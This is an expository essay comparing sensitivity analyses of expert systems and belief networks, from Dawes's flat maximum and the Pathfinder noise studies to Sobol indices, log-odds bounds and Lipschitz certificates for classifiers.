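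Dawes calls a linear model proper if its weights give the best possible predictions, and improper if they are chosen by intuition or at random, or are all equal. He and Corrigan compared the two kinds on data from five studies. For each study they built 10,000 models with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that it pointed in the right direction. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

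| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
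| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On average, the random models did at least as well as the human judges, and equal weights did better than random ones. The optimal weights have an unfair advantage in the table because they are scored on the same data they were fitted to. When the researchers estimated weights from part of the data and tested them on the rest, the correlation for the faculty ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.38, well below the 0.48 for equal weights. Dawes explains that estimated weights are unstable in small samples and need perhaps 15 or 20 observations per variable to beat equal weights.

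Dawes attributes the success of crude weights to a flat maximum, a term he borrows from von Winterfeldt and Edwards for a region in which changing a model's numbers hardly changes its performance. Take two uncorrelated variables, X and Y, with the same spread. The scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y reverse the weights, but Dawes notes that they still have a correlation of 0.80. (If X and Y each have a variance of 1, the scores have a covariance of 4 and each has a variance of 5, so the correlation is 4/5.) Smaller errors in the weights matter far less. If the best score is X + Y, using X + 1.2Y instead gives a score that has a correlation of 0.996 with the best one. Close to the best weights, performance is near the top of a smooth curve, where the slope is almost zero, so halving an error in the weights cuts the loss in performance to about a quarter.

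This holds only under certain conditions. Someone has to choose relevant variables and put them on a common scale, since adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would make the grades irrelevant. The signs also have to be right, because X + Y and X - Y have a correlation of 0. The variables should not be negatively correlated either. If X and Y have a correlation of -0.5, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at only 0.5. Dawes also requires that a higher value of each variable predict a higher outcome, whatever the values of the others. Clancey's umbrella rules break this condition, because summer on its own was evidence against rain, but it raised his belief in rain when there were clouds and a forecast of rain.

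Even under these conditions, the maximum is not always very flat. In the study of neurosis and psychosis, the correlation was about a quarter lower than the best one with equal weights, and about a third lower with random weights. Those losses were large enough that doctors would have had good reason to want better weights.

Ng and Abramson describe a chess result more like Dawes's. In a tournament of 28,000 games, Abramson compared expert, statistically fitted, equal and random weights for the pieces, and no set proved superior to the others.

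A flat maximum makes it hard to tell which numbers are right, since good and mediocre ones perform about equally well. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) disputes the common view of this as a "curse of insensitivity". If several models perform alike, a developer can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use. MYCIN's developers similarly kept one number per rule, although a sounder theory would have required two or more from their experts.

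### Whether the lesson carries over to other systems

Both results support using rough numbers, but MYCIN's stability probably has little to do with the effect Dawes described. His models add up several variables, so the rest dilute an error in one weight. MYCIN often based a conclusion on only one rule, so there were no others to dilute an error. Dawes also measured correlation over a whole group, which can stay high even when individual cases cross a cut-off. In MYCIN, crossing the cut-off changes which rules apply.

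Another of Dawes's examples is closer to MYCIN's choice of therapies. The Denver police were choosing a new bullet, and the parties could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the risk of injury. The researchers who advised them used equal weights and found a bullet that everyone accepted. But any sensible weights would have picked one of just eight bullets, because every other candidate was worse than one of these on one measure and no better on the other. Having few good options limits how much the weights can matter, and MYCIN was choosing from a limited number of drugs that each covered many organisms.

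A system with a different task may lack that protection. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the hypothesis with the highest certainty was correct. The chapter also notes that certainties climb quickly towards 1 when many rules support a conclusion. Ten rules with a factor of 0.3 give a combined certainty of 0.972, and ten with a factor of 0.4 give 0.994. A system with many rules supporting each conclusion would look very stable in a sensitivity test but would have trouble telling a well-supported hypothesis from a moderately supported one.

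These limits mattered because certainty factors had spread far beyond MYCIN. Schocken and Wang (1992), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity*, report that many commercial shells used some version of them. A developer who used one of these shells and relied on MYCIN's result would have been assuming that a different program, with different rules, was stable in the same way. Yet Kopcso and colleagues had found that shells differed even in how they handled the factors. Ng and Abramson had reason to doubt that such results carry over, because their own tests of Pathfinder, a system for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, showed that it was sensitive to even small errors in its numbers.

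## How can the choice of perturbation reverse the verdict?

Ng and Abramson found that Pathfinder was sensitive to small errors, then reversed that finding within a year of publishing it. Their second study used the same system and test cases but a different kind of noise. Accuracy stayed at 96 percent, whereas it had fallen to 61 percent in the first study.

### Two tests of Pathfinder

Pathfinder is a belief network, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. It covers 63 diseases of the lymph system and more than 100 symptoms. A link from a disease to a symptom carries the probability that a patient with the disease will show the symptom. Pathfinder assumes that each patient has exactly one of the diseases. It starts with each disease's prior probability, which is its probability before anyone has examined the patient, and then applies Bayes' theorem. In the simplest case,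 it multiplies each disease's prior by the probabilities of the observed symptoms given that disease, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In 1990, Ng and Abramson ran 60 "classic" cases with known diagnoses through the original network, which ranked the right disease first in 59. They then added random noise from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 to every conditional probability and rescaled the probabilities. For each standard deviation of the noise, they made five noisy copies of the network and ran all 60 cases on each, which gave 300 diagnoses.

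In 1991 they kept this design but left probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged. They converted every other probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 - p)), added the random number to the log-odds and converted the result back to a probability. The log-odds scale stretches the regions near 0 and 1, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Correct diagnoses, noise added to the probability (1990) | Correct diagnoses, noise added to the log-odds (1991) |
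|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.005 | 90.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.01 | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| 0.025 | 78.0% | 96.0% |
| 0.05 | 70.7% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 61.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.25 | 36.7% | 90.3% |

The two kinds of noise also give different results when every disease starts with the same prior. The original network then gets 88.3 percent of cases right. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers this to 62.3 percent for the first kind and 85.7 percent for the second.

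In the first paper, Ng and Abramson concluded from the collapse that the probabilities supplied by Pathfinder's expert must already have been close to the best available, because even slight noise made the diagnoses worse. In the second, they called the decision to vary the 0s and 1s "undoubtedly a mistake" and concluded that Pathfinder had a flat maximum after all. A developer who read only the first paper would spend far more of an expert's time refining probabilities than one who read only the second.

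The numbers in Pathfinder do matter. When Ng and Abramson replaced all the conditional probabilities with random ones, the system could hardly tell one disease from another, whereas Dawes's linear models had worked tolerably with random weights.

### Why the first kind of noise did so much damage

A conditional probability of 0 rules out a disease, however strongly the other symptoms favour it. Suppose a patient has a symptom that occurs in 2 percent of people with disease A and never in people with disease B, while the patient's other symptoms together favour B by ten to one. The network diagnoses A. If noise then raises the probability of that symptom given B from 0 to 0.004, which is less than one standard deviation at the lowest noise level in the table, B's support becomes 10 × 0.004 = 0.04, against 0.02 for A, and the diagnosis changes to B.

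Noise cannot offset this by strengthening a veto, because no probability can be below 0. There are also 62 other diseases, and only one of them has to become more probable than the correct one to displace it.

Small probabilities are also affected, but less severely. Adding 0.005 to a probability of 0.5 increases it by 1 percent, but adding 0.005 to 0.01 increases it by half. Bayes' theorem multiplies probabilities, so for a symptom that the patient has, the effect depends on the proportional change. The next table shows what a perturbation of 0.1 does on each scale.

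| Original probability | After adding 0.1 to the probability | After adding 0.1 to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.109 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.909 |

Adding 0.1 to the probability of a symptom that 1 percent of patients show makes it eleven times as common, while adding 0.1 to its log-odds makes it only about 10 percent more common. Adding 0.1 to a probability of 0.90 means that every patient with the disease must have the symptom, so its absence would rule out the disease.

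### Whether the second scheme is fairer or only gentler

Noise with the same standard deviation is a smaller perturbation in log-odds than on the probability scale. A small shift d in log-odds moves a probability p by about p(1 - p)d, which is never more than a quarter of d. Noise of 0.1 in log-odds therefore moves even a probability near 0.5 by only about 0.025, so the comparable 1990 result is the one for noise of 0.025 on the probability scale. Accuracy was 96.3 percent in log-odds and 78.0 percent on the probability scale, a gap of 18 points instead of the 35 points in the row for 0.1. About half of the apparent difference comes from the log-odds noise moving probabilities less.

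The rest must come from the ends of the scale, but the studies cannot show whether the vetoes or the small probabilities were mainly responsible, because Ng and Abramson changed the treatment of both at once. A third run that added noise directly to the probabilities but held the 0s and 1s fixed would have separated the two effects.

Probabilities of 0 and 1 have to stay fixed when the perturbation is made in log-odds, because their log-odds are minus and plus infinity. Ng and Abramson defend this exemption, arguing that these values express certainty and that only degrees of belief are open to refinement. That is right for a 0 that is true by definition, but an expert may also write 0 for something he has never seen. The exemption then leaves one of the most consequential guesses in the network untested. It would be better to ask the expert which 0s are true by definition and to try a small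 positive value in place of the others.

How much noise is realistic also matters. A shift of 0.1 in log-odds changes the odds by about 10 percent, and a shift of 0.25 changes them by 28 percent, but experts can disagree by far more. In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, which dates from the late 1980s, Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013) asked motorcycle mechanics how often various engine components failed and how long each took to test. The mechanics' estimates of testing times differed by up to a factor of three. For a given symptom, they did not even agree on which components failed more often, perhaps because those at dealerships saw newer motorcycles than those in garages.

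Kalagnanam and Henrion compared the order in which mechanics tested components with an order calculated from the estimates, which starts with components that are quick to test and likely to fail. The calculated order was 14 percent faster on average. They described the noise they added to the estimates with an error factor, where a factor of 2 means that about 70 percent of the noisy values lie between half and twice the original estimate. The calculated order remained faster for error factors up to 2.5.

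By this measure, the largest normal noise in the Pathfinder follow-up had an error factor of only about 1.3, yet accuracy dropped to 90.3 percent. The log-odds scheme spreads noise more evenly across the scale, but Ng and Abramson used too little noise to show that rough probabilities are good enough. When they also tried uniformly distributed noise in log-odds, accuracy fell to 65.3 percent.

### Much larger noise in liver disease

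The most extensive experiments of the period went to the opposite extreme. In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) used networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. They added noise, changed how an expert's verbal frequencies were converted into probabilities, reduced four grades of severity to "present" and "absent", and tested cases with diseases outside the network. Extreme changes to the conversion, large amounts of noise and diseases outside the network each lowered performance only modestly, and reducing the severity grades had no significant effect.

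Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, a companion paper that dates from 1996, describe the noise experiment in detail. They took three networks, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, from a larger one with 365. They added noise separately to three kinds of probability:

- links, the chance that a disease causes a finding
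- leaks, the chance that a finding appears without any cause in the network
- priors, the chance of each disease before any findings

For each kind they used three noise levels and made ten noisy copies of each network. With the three originals, that came to 273 networks and 291,200 runs.

The researchers generated cases from the full network's probabilities because there would have been too few real patients, so they knew which diseases were present in each case. They revealed the findings in five phases, from the complaints a patient volunteers to the results of a biopsy. Each network's score was the average probability it assigned to the true state of each disease, present or absent.

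Without noise, the networks scored 0.73 on diseases that were present and 0.97 on those that were absent. Noise in the links made the networks miss more diseases, because on average it weakened the evidence from each finding. Noise in the leaks caused more false alarms, and noise in the priors slightly worsened both scores. Henrion and colleagues call the overall losses surprisingly small, though the highest noise level in the leaks or the priors sharply reduced performance.

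The 1996 experiment used logarithms to base 10, so its standard deviations are not directly comparable with Ng and Abramson's. Its lowest level, a standard deviation of 1, corresponds to 2.3 on Ng and Abramson's scale, about nine times the largest normal noise in the Pathfinder study. One standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. At this level and above, most noisy probabilities end up near 0 or 1. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argued that differences in sensitivity found with log-odds noise may be valid only while the noise distribution has a single peak. At all three levels in the 1996 experiment, the distribution had more than one peak.

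Ng and Abramson's normal noise stopped at a factor of about 1.3, and Henrion and colleagues started at 10, so neither set of experiments covered the range in which the mechanics disagreed. Because performance in the liver networks fell steadily as the noise grew, a factor of three should have reduced it less than a factor of ten did. One can't say the same of Pathfinder, which was already losing accuracy at 1.3.

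### Why the liver networks looked so stable

Henrion and colleagues attribute part of the stability to their own score, which is the average probability a system assigns to the truth. They imagine patients who each have a 0.7 chance of a disease. System A always reports 0.7, while System B reports 1.0 for a random half of the patients and 0.4 for the rest. Over many patients, both systems score 0.58 because B's errors cancel out.

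The difference between A and B would matter to a patient. If a doctor treats whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, B withholds treatment from half of these patients and A from none. Ng and Abramson also scored Pathfinder with a quadratic rule, which doubles the probability given to the correct disease and subtracts the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. That rule penalises confident mistakes, and it would give A 0.58 and B 0.40. A tester can therefore reverse the verdict by changing either the scoring rule or the noise. But the Pathfinder reversal does not depend on the scoring rule. With noise of 0.1, the quadratic score fell from 0.88 to 0.44 in the first study and stayed at 0.88 in the second.

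The other explanation is that a network with plenty of evidence usually gives a final probability close to 0 or 1, where noise changes it little. Halving the odds lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.98, but lowers 0.50 to 0.33. The liver networks gave the truth an average probability of 0.978 when they had all five phases of findings.

Henrion and colleagues also calculated the effect of applying noise directly to a final probability. For an error factor of about 2, the expected error was at most 0.021, and it was zero for a final probability of 0.5. But a single noisy run could easily change that 0.5 to 0.33 or 0.67. The small expected error is therefore reassuring about the average over many patients, but much less so about any individual patient.

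They caution that their results concern diagnosis and that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive. Their networks also relied heavily on the "noisy-OR", a standard formula in which each disease has its own independent chance of producing a finding. Networks that combine causes in other ways might respond differently.

### One number at a time, or all together

Both Pathfinder studies perturbed all the conditional probabilities at once, except that the 1991 study left 0s and 1s unchanged. A tester who perturbs one probability at a time may reach a different verdict, even with the same step size.

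Suppose two rules in a MYCIN-style system support the same conclusion, each with a certainty factor of 0.15 and a premise known to be true. Together they give 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2775, which is above the threshold of 0.2. Lowering either factor to 0.10 gives 0.235, and the system still accepts the conclusion. Lowering both gives 0.19, and the system rejects it. Changing one factor at a time would therefore make the decision look stable, although both errors are small and one expert could easily make them together.

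A tester who had recorded the certainties could have predicted this. Each change alone lowers the certainty by 0.0425, so both together should lower it by about 0.085, to 0.1925. The two factors hardly interact in the formula, but they do interact in the decision, because either loss alone leaves the certainty above the threshold and both together take it below.

In a belief network, the probabilities can interact. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) gives an example with two medical tests and a disease. Raising the probability that one test is positive barely changes the probability of disease. The slopes are 0.015 and 0.060, so raising either probability alone by 0.1 adds at most 0.006. Raising both together increases the probability of disease steeply.

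*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes a general argument against changing one input at a time. Suppose a model has ten inputs, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the original case sets them all to 0.5. The possible combinations form a ten-dimensional cube. A tester who moves one input at a time, even to its limits, never gets more than 0.5 from the centre, so every run falls within a sphere that just touches the cube's faces. In three dimensions, that sphere fills about half of the cube. In ten dimensions, it fills a quarter of one percent, according to *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017). If all ten inputs are independently uncertain over their whole ranges, the true combination is almost sure to lie outside the sphere.

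The argument against changing one input at a time applies only if the inputs interact. In a model that simply adds up its inputs, the effects of single changes predict the effect of every combination. But testers seldom know in advance that a model is additive, and a system with thresholds is not. Even so, 96 percent of the sensitivity analyses published in 2014 changed one input at a time, according to UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), a summary that Saltelli wrote for general readers.

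Saltelli and colleagues concede that varying one input at a time has its attractions. The tester knows which input caused any change in the output. Varying several inputs together is also more likely to crash the model, although they count this as an advantage because it exposes bugs. And when every input varies, the output may range so widely that whoever commissioned the work will not want to see it.

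Joint noise does not show which probabilities caused the harm. Ng and Abramson noticed that Pathfinder's diagnosis of hairy cell leukemia rested entirely on one symptom, the presence of hairy cells, and that noise in the probabilities for that symptom did great harm. Diagnoses that drew on many features were less affected. They thought this made their test somewhat unfair, because an expert is least likely to be wrong about such an obvious symptom. However, they judged that Pathfinder had too many pairs of a disease and a symptom, more than 6,000, to examine individually.

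### Dividing up the variation

Sobol indices measure how much each uncertain number contributes to the variance, or spread, of the output when all the numbers vary at once. To calculate them, the tester gives each number a probability distribution, varies the numbers together and measures the variance of the output.

The first-order index of a number is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the tester could fix that number at its true value. In symbols, for an output f and a number θ,

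S = Var(E[f | θ]) / Var(f),

where E[f | θ] is the average output for a given θ when all the other numbers vary. The total index also includes the effects that θ has in combination with other numbers. To find it, the tester holds all the other numbers fixed, measures the variance that θ alone produces, averages this over the possible values of the others and divides by Var(f). If the two indices are equal, θ does not interact with anything. If the total index is close to zero, the tester can set θ to any reasonable value.

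The two rules with factors of 0.15 show the difference. Let each factor be 0.15 or 0.10 with equal probability, independently of the other, and let the output be 1 if the system accepts the conclusion and 0 if it rejects it. The system rejects it only when both factors are low, so the output has a mean of 3/4 and a variance of 3/16. The average output is 1 when the first factor is high and 1/2 when it is low. These averages have a variance of 1/16, so the factor's first-order index is 1/3. Its total index is 2/3. The second factor has the same indices by symmetry, and the remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two. Changing one factor at a time from the original case would suggest that neither matters, because the system still accepts the conclusion when only one factor is low.

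If the output is the certainty instead of the decision, each factor has a first-order index of almost exactly 1/2, and the interaction accounts for almost nothing. The indices depend on which output the tester chose to measure, and here the certainty and the decision behave very differently.

Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli calculated Sobol indices for eight belief networks. The largest gap between a probability's total and first-order indices averaged no more than 0.15 in any network and less than 0.1 in seven of them, so interactions were usually modest. They looked most closely at a network built from 30,985 responses to a European survey about the COVID-19 pandemic, treating 55 of its probabilities as uncertain. They ranked these probabilities by their indices and by the slopes that a one-at-a-time test would find, and the two rankings agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of about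 0.5. One probability had the second-steepest slope but indices of only about 0.0001.

They take this as evidence that one-at-a-time tests mislead, but interactions cannot explain why the slopes and the first-order indices rank the probabilities differently. The output they measured is a straight-line function of each probability. If the probabilities vary independently around their original values with equal variances, each first-order index is proportional to the square of the slope, so the two rankings should match.

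One possible cause is that Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli gave every uncertain probability the same variance of 0.02, a standard deviation of about 0.14, whether its original value was 0.5 or 0.026. A probability that averages 0.026 can vary that much only if it is nearly always close to 0 and occasionally close to 1. Few experts who estimated a probability at 0.026 would have meant that, yet five of the twenty probabilities with the highest total indices had original values below 0.04.

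## Can sensitivity be calculated instead of sampled?

The tests of Pathfinder and the liver networks measured sensitivity by sampling random noise. A tester who knows the formula that links a number to the output can often calculate the effect of changing that number without sampling. For some systems, the calculation also gives a guarantee about untested perturbations.

### Errors in a single rule

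The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory supplied an early method of this kind to NASA's Langley Research Center, which had commissioned Rushby's report. *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Systems Containing Embedded Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Beaton, Adams and Harrison, 1989) sets out to calculate how errors in a system's facts and rules affect its conclusions. It expresses facts and rules as probabilities and defines an error as the true probability minus the one the system uses.

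Take a rule "if I then O". O can be true with or without I, so its probability is

P(O) = P(O|I) P(I) + P(O|not I) P(not I),

where P(O|I) is the probability of O when I is true. To find the error in P(O), write each true probability as the system's value plus an error, multiply out and subtract the system's own P(O). With Δ for "error in", the result is

ΔP(O) = [P(O|I) - P(O|not I)] ΔP(I) + P(I) ΔP(O|I) + P(not I) ΔP(O|not I) + products of errors.

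Suppose the system uses P(I) = 0.7, P(O|I) = 0.9 and P(O|not I) = 0.1, which gives O a probability of 0.66. The true values of P(I) and P(O|I) are 0.8 and 0.85, so the errors are +0.1 and -0.05. The error in I contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, the error in the rule contributes 0.7 × (-0.05) = -0.035, and the product of the two errors contributes -0.005. The total is 0.04, which is the difference between 0.66 and the true probability of O, 0.70.

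A tester seldom knows the true values, but the multipliers are useful without them. In this example, the multipliers are 0.8 for P(I), 0.7 for P(O|I) and 0.3 for P(O|not I), so an expert with limited time should spend the least of it on P(O|not I). A tester can calculate the multipliers from the system's own numbers, without perturbed runs.

When a premise I combines several conditions, such as "A and B", the error in its probability also depends on how likely B is when A is true. Beaton and colleagues assume that the rule base contains or implies this conditional probability, which is a strong assumption if the system's builders wrote down one number per rule.

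### Chains of rules

Suppose O is also the premise of a second rule, "if O then Q", with P(Q|O) = 0.8 and P(Q|not O) = 0.3. The second rule multiplies an error in P(O) by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The first rule multiplies an error in P(I) by 0.8, so the two rules together multiply it by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

For longer chains, Beaton and colleagues track the errors with matrices. They list every error in a column and drop the products of errors, which are usually small. When a rule fires, it changes only the error in its own conclusion, so the matrix for that firing is the identity matrix, which leaves every entry unchanged, with one row replaced by the rule's multipliers. The table shows the matrices for the two rules, reduced to the errors in I, O and Q. Each cell is one row of a matrix.

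| New error in | First rule | Second rule | Both rules, multiplied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| O | 0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| Q | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 |

The full column also includes errors in the rules, so the same multiplication shows that an error in P(O|I) changes Q by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 times the size of that error. The column also has an entry for every pair of facts, so a system with 100 facts and 300 rules would have a column of 10,700 errors. The Draper team acknowledged that the calculation might become difficult for large knowledge bases.

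A more serious limit is that the matrices hold only for one sequence of rule firings. In the Draper team's example system, one rule gives a conclusion a probability of 0.9 if a measured angle is below 4.5 degrees, and another gives it 0.2 just above that. A matrix calculated at 4.4 degrees contains only the rule that fired, so it cannot predict what happens at 4.6. In a system like MYCIN, the method would miss many of the perturbations that matter most, so the tester would still have to run the system on each side of every cut-off.

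### An expert system that made an aircraft less reliable

In the Draper report's worked example, Beaton and colleagues assumed values for all the probabilities they needed, so they could calculate the system's performance directly, without using the matrices.

The example is a fighter aircraft that has four control surfaces and can fly with any three. A fast fault-detection algorithm switches off any surface it classifies as failed, but it is sometimes wrong. A 16-rule expert system, which has seconds to decide instead of milliseconds, can veto the algorithm and return the surface to use. The team calculated how often the expert system would correct a false alarm and how often it would overrule a correct detection. Correcting a false alarm was more likely at every veto threshold they tried. A simulation agreed with the calculated probabilities to within about 0.006.

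They then put these probabilities into a Markov model, which tracks the chance of moving between states such as "no failures" and "aircraft lost". At every threshold, the aircraft was less reliable with the expert system than without it.

The reason is that a false alarm only deprives the aircraft of a surface it can do without, whereas the team assumed that a wrong veto loses the aircraft. By the team's figures, correcting every false alarm would lower the probability of losing the aircraft in an hour's flight by only about 2.5 in a billion. Real failures occur at a rate of 4 per 100,000 hours, so to break even the expert system could veto no more than about one in 15,000 of them. Adjusting the threshold could not make wrong vetoes that rare. The team had spent only about one person-month on the rules and did not think the poor design mattered, but was pleased that a calculation could reveal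 it so early.

### One probability in a belief network

In the Draper formula, the multiplier on an error in P(I) is a difference between two probabilities, so it can never be larger than 1. A belief network can be much more sensitive because it also computes the probabilities of causes from evidence.

*When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011; first published in 2002) uses a small network about a building's fire alarm. Fire or tampering can set off the alarm, the alarm makes people leave, and their leaving leads to a report. Fire also causes smoke. If there is smoke but no report, the network gives fire a probability of 0.25.

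Let x be the probability of smoke when there is no fire, which the network sets at 0.01. The probability of fire given this evidence is then

f(x) = 0.003165 / (0.003165 + 0.9684x).

The number 0.003165 is the probability of fire, smoke and no report together, and 0.9684 is the probability of no fire and no report. Reducing x from 0.01 to 0.003 raises the probability of fire from 0.25 to 0.52. At x = 0.01, the slope of f is about -19, so a small error in x changes the answer by about 19 times as much. The slope is steep because the network divides by the probability of the evidence, which is only 0.013.

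A function like f, which gives an output probability for every value of one number in the network, is called a sensitivity function. It always has the same form,

(αx + β) / (γx + δ),

where α, β, γ and δ are constants. A network calculates the probability of a complete set of values by multiplying together one entry from each variable's table. The number x therefore appears in such a product at most once, either as x itself or in an entry that has to change with it, such as 1 - x. Adding up the products that match the evidence gives a straight-line function of x. Adding up those that match both the evidence and the conclusion gives another, and the output probability is the second sum divided by the first.

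If a variable has more than two values, the tester must also decide how the other entries change. Testers usually keep those entries in the same proportion to one another. For example, if three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the tester raises the first to 0.8, the others become 0.15 and 0.05.

Knowing the form of the function greatly reduces the computation needed. *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (Kjærulff and van der Gaag, 2013), which dates from 2000, reports that varying every number systematically takes thousands of runs. Earlier methods needed about three runs for each number. The paper's method needs one pass of calculation inwards through the network and two outwards to find the sensitivity functions of one output for all the numbers.

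They also explain why the whole function is better than its slope. In the fire example, reducing x from 0.01 to 0.003 raises the probability of fire to 0.52, but extrapolating from the slope at 0.01 gives only about 0.38.

The saving is much smaller when several numbers change together. With n numbers, the top and bottom of the fraction can each have 2^n constants, or 1,024 for ten numbers. *The diameter of a stochastic matrix* (2024) reports that most analysts therefore still vary one table entry at a time, despite recent advances. This means they can miss the interactions Saltelli and colleagues warned about.

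*Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) handles joint changes differently. It leaves uncertain probabilities as symbols, states any constraints on them and uses a solver to find the highest and lowest possible outputs. In its example about wet grass, the probability of rain is x and the probability that the sprinkler is on is 0.5x. The probability that the grass is wet is then 0.05 + 1.1x - 0.305x². If we know only that x lies between 0.2 and 0.3, the probability of wet grass lies between about 0.26 and 0.35. This range accounts for every value of x between those limits. It also preserves the link between the rain and sprinkler probabilities, which a test that varied them separately would break. The method suits problems with little data, such as the arms-control inspections that Beaumont and Huth studied.

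### Working backwards from the answer

A tester can also start with a desired change in the output and calculate which changes to the network would produce it. Chan and Darwiche built a program called SamIam that does this. In one of their examples, people have reported an evacuation but there is no smoke, and the network gives tampering a probability of 0.50. An expert who thought this should be at least 0.65 could use SamIam to find which numbers to change. Only two would be enough on their own. The expert could reduce the probability of a false report from 0.01 to 0.0047, or raise the prior probability of tampering from 0.02 to 0.036. No change to a single number in the tables for fire, smoke, alarm or leaving would be enough.

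Both suggested changes are small, and few people could say from experience whether 0.02 or 0.036 is more accurate, yet they alter the answer by 0.15. This surprised Chan and Darwiche, since the liver-disease experiments had suggested that belief networks were robust, and they looked for a general rule for when such changes matter.

### A bound for any belief network

They found the rule in log-odds. If a tester changes a probability in the table of a variable with two values, the log-odds of any output move no further than the log-odds of that probability. In symbols, if the probability goes from p to p' and the output from q to q', then

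|ln(q'/(1 - q')) - ln(q/(1 - q))| ≤ |ln(p'/(1 - p')) - ln(p/(1 - p))|.

The proof first shows that the slope of the output with respect to p is at most q(1 - q) / (p(1 - p)) in size. Adding up these slopes over the whole change from p to p' gives the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the network's structure or its other numbers, so a tester can apply it without running anything.

For example, raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies its odds by 1.5. An output of 0.90 has odds of 9. After the change, those odds must stay between 6 and 13.5, so the output must stay between about 0.857 and 0.931.

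Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 is a much smaller step, but it multiplies the odds by about 10, so an output of 0.50 could go as high as 0.91. A simple network reaches this limit. Suppose X has a probability of 0.001, Y independently has a probability of 0.999, and we learn that they are either both true or both false. The two cases were equally likely beforehand, so Y now has a probability of 0.50. If the probability of X is 0.01 instead, Y has a probability of 0.91.

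The bound explains why noise in log-odds was the fairer test of Pathfinder, and it shows an expert where to be careful. The table lists how high a tester can raise a probability and still be certain that the output moves by no more than 0.05.

| Original probability | Highest safe value if the output is 0.90 | Highest safe value if the output is 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.120 |
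| 0.50 | 0.614 | 0.551 |
| 0.90 | 0.935 | 0.917 |

The allowances are smallest for probabilities near 0 or 1, and smaller in the right-hand column because an output of 0.60 can change more. Like Henrion and colleagues, Chan and Darwiche attribute some of the robustness of the liver networks to their extreme outputs. Kjærulff and van der Gaag doubt that those experiments are conclusive, and cite a medical study by Coupé and colleagues that found high sensitivities using data from real patients.

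For a particular network, the true effect may be much smaller than the bound allows. When the prior probability of tampering rises from 0.02 to 0.036, the bound places the probability of fire between 0.016 and 0.053, while the true probability falls from 0.029 to 0.021. In the earlier smoke example, though, the bound allows at most 0.53 and the true value is 0.52. *Exploiting Evidence-dependent Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) offers a compromise that tightens the bound by taking the evidence into account, using one inward and one outward pass through the network.

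The bound also becomes weak when many numbers are wrong. Because it holds for any network, a tester can apply it to each change in turn and add up the shifts in log-odds. If ten probabilities each have their odds multiplied by 1.5, the output's odds could change by a factor of 58, and an output of 0.90 could fall as low as 0.14. Errors would rarely all move the output in the same direction, but the bound has to allow for that case, so it guarantees almost nothing for a network with thousands of uncertain probabilities.

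### Certificates for neural networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies numbers by learned weights and applies a simple function to the results. Because a network may have millions of weights and no expert chose them, researchers have mostly studied perturbations of the input rather than the weights. For example, an image classifier scores each possible label and chooses the one with the highest score, and a change to the image too small to see can sometimes alter that choice.

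A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the bound is L, the distance between the scores for any two inputs is at most L times the distance between the inputs. Both distances are Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The bound applies to the scores and not to the chosen label, which jumps from one value to another.

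The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, show that no perturbation smaller than

margin / (√2 × L)

can change the label. This distance is a certified radius, and the guarantee is a certificate. The √2 allows for a perturbation that lowers the winning score and raises its rival at the same time. If L is 1 and the scores of the top two labels are 0.7 and 0.5, the margin is 0.2 and the certified radius is about 0.141. The tester gets this guarantee from a single run of the network, and it covers every possible perturbation of that size.

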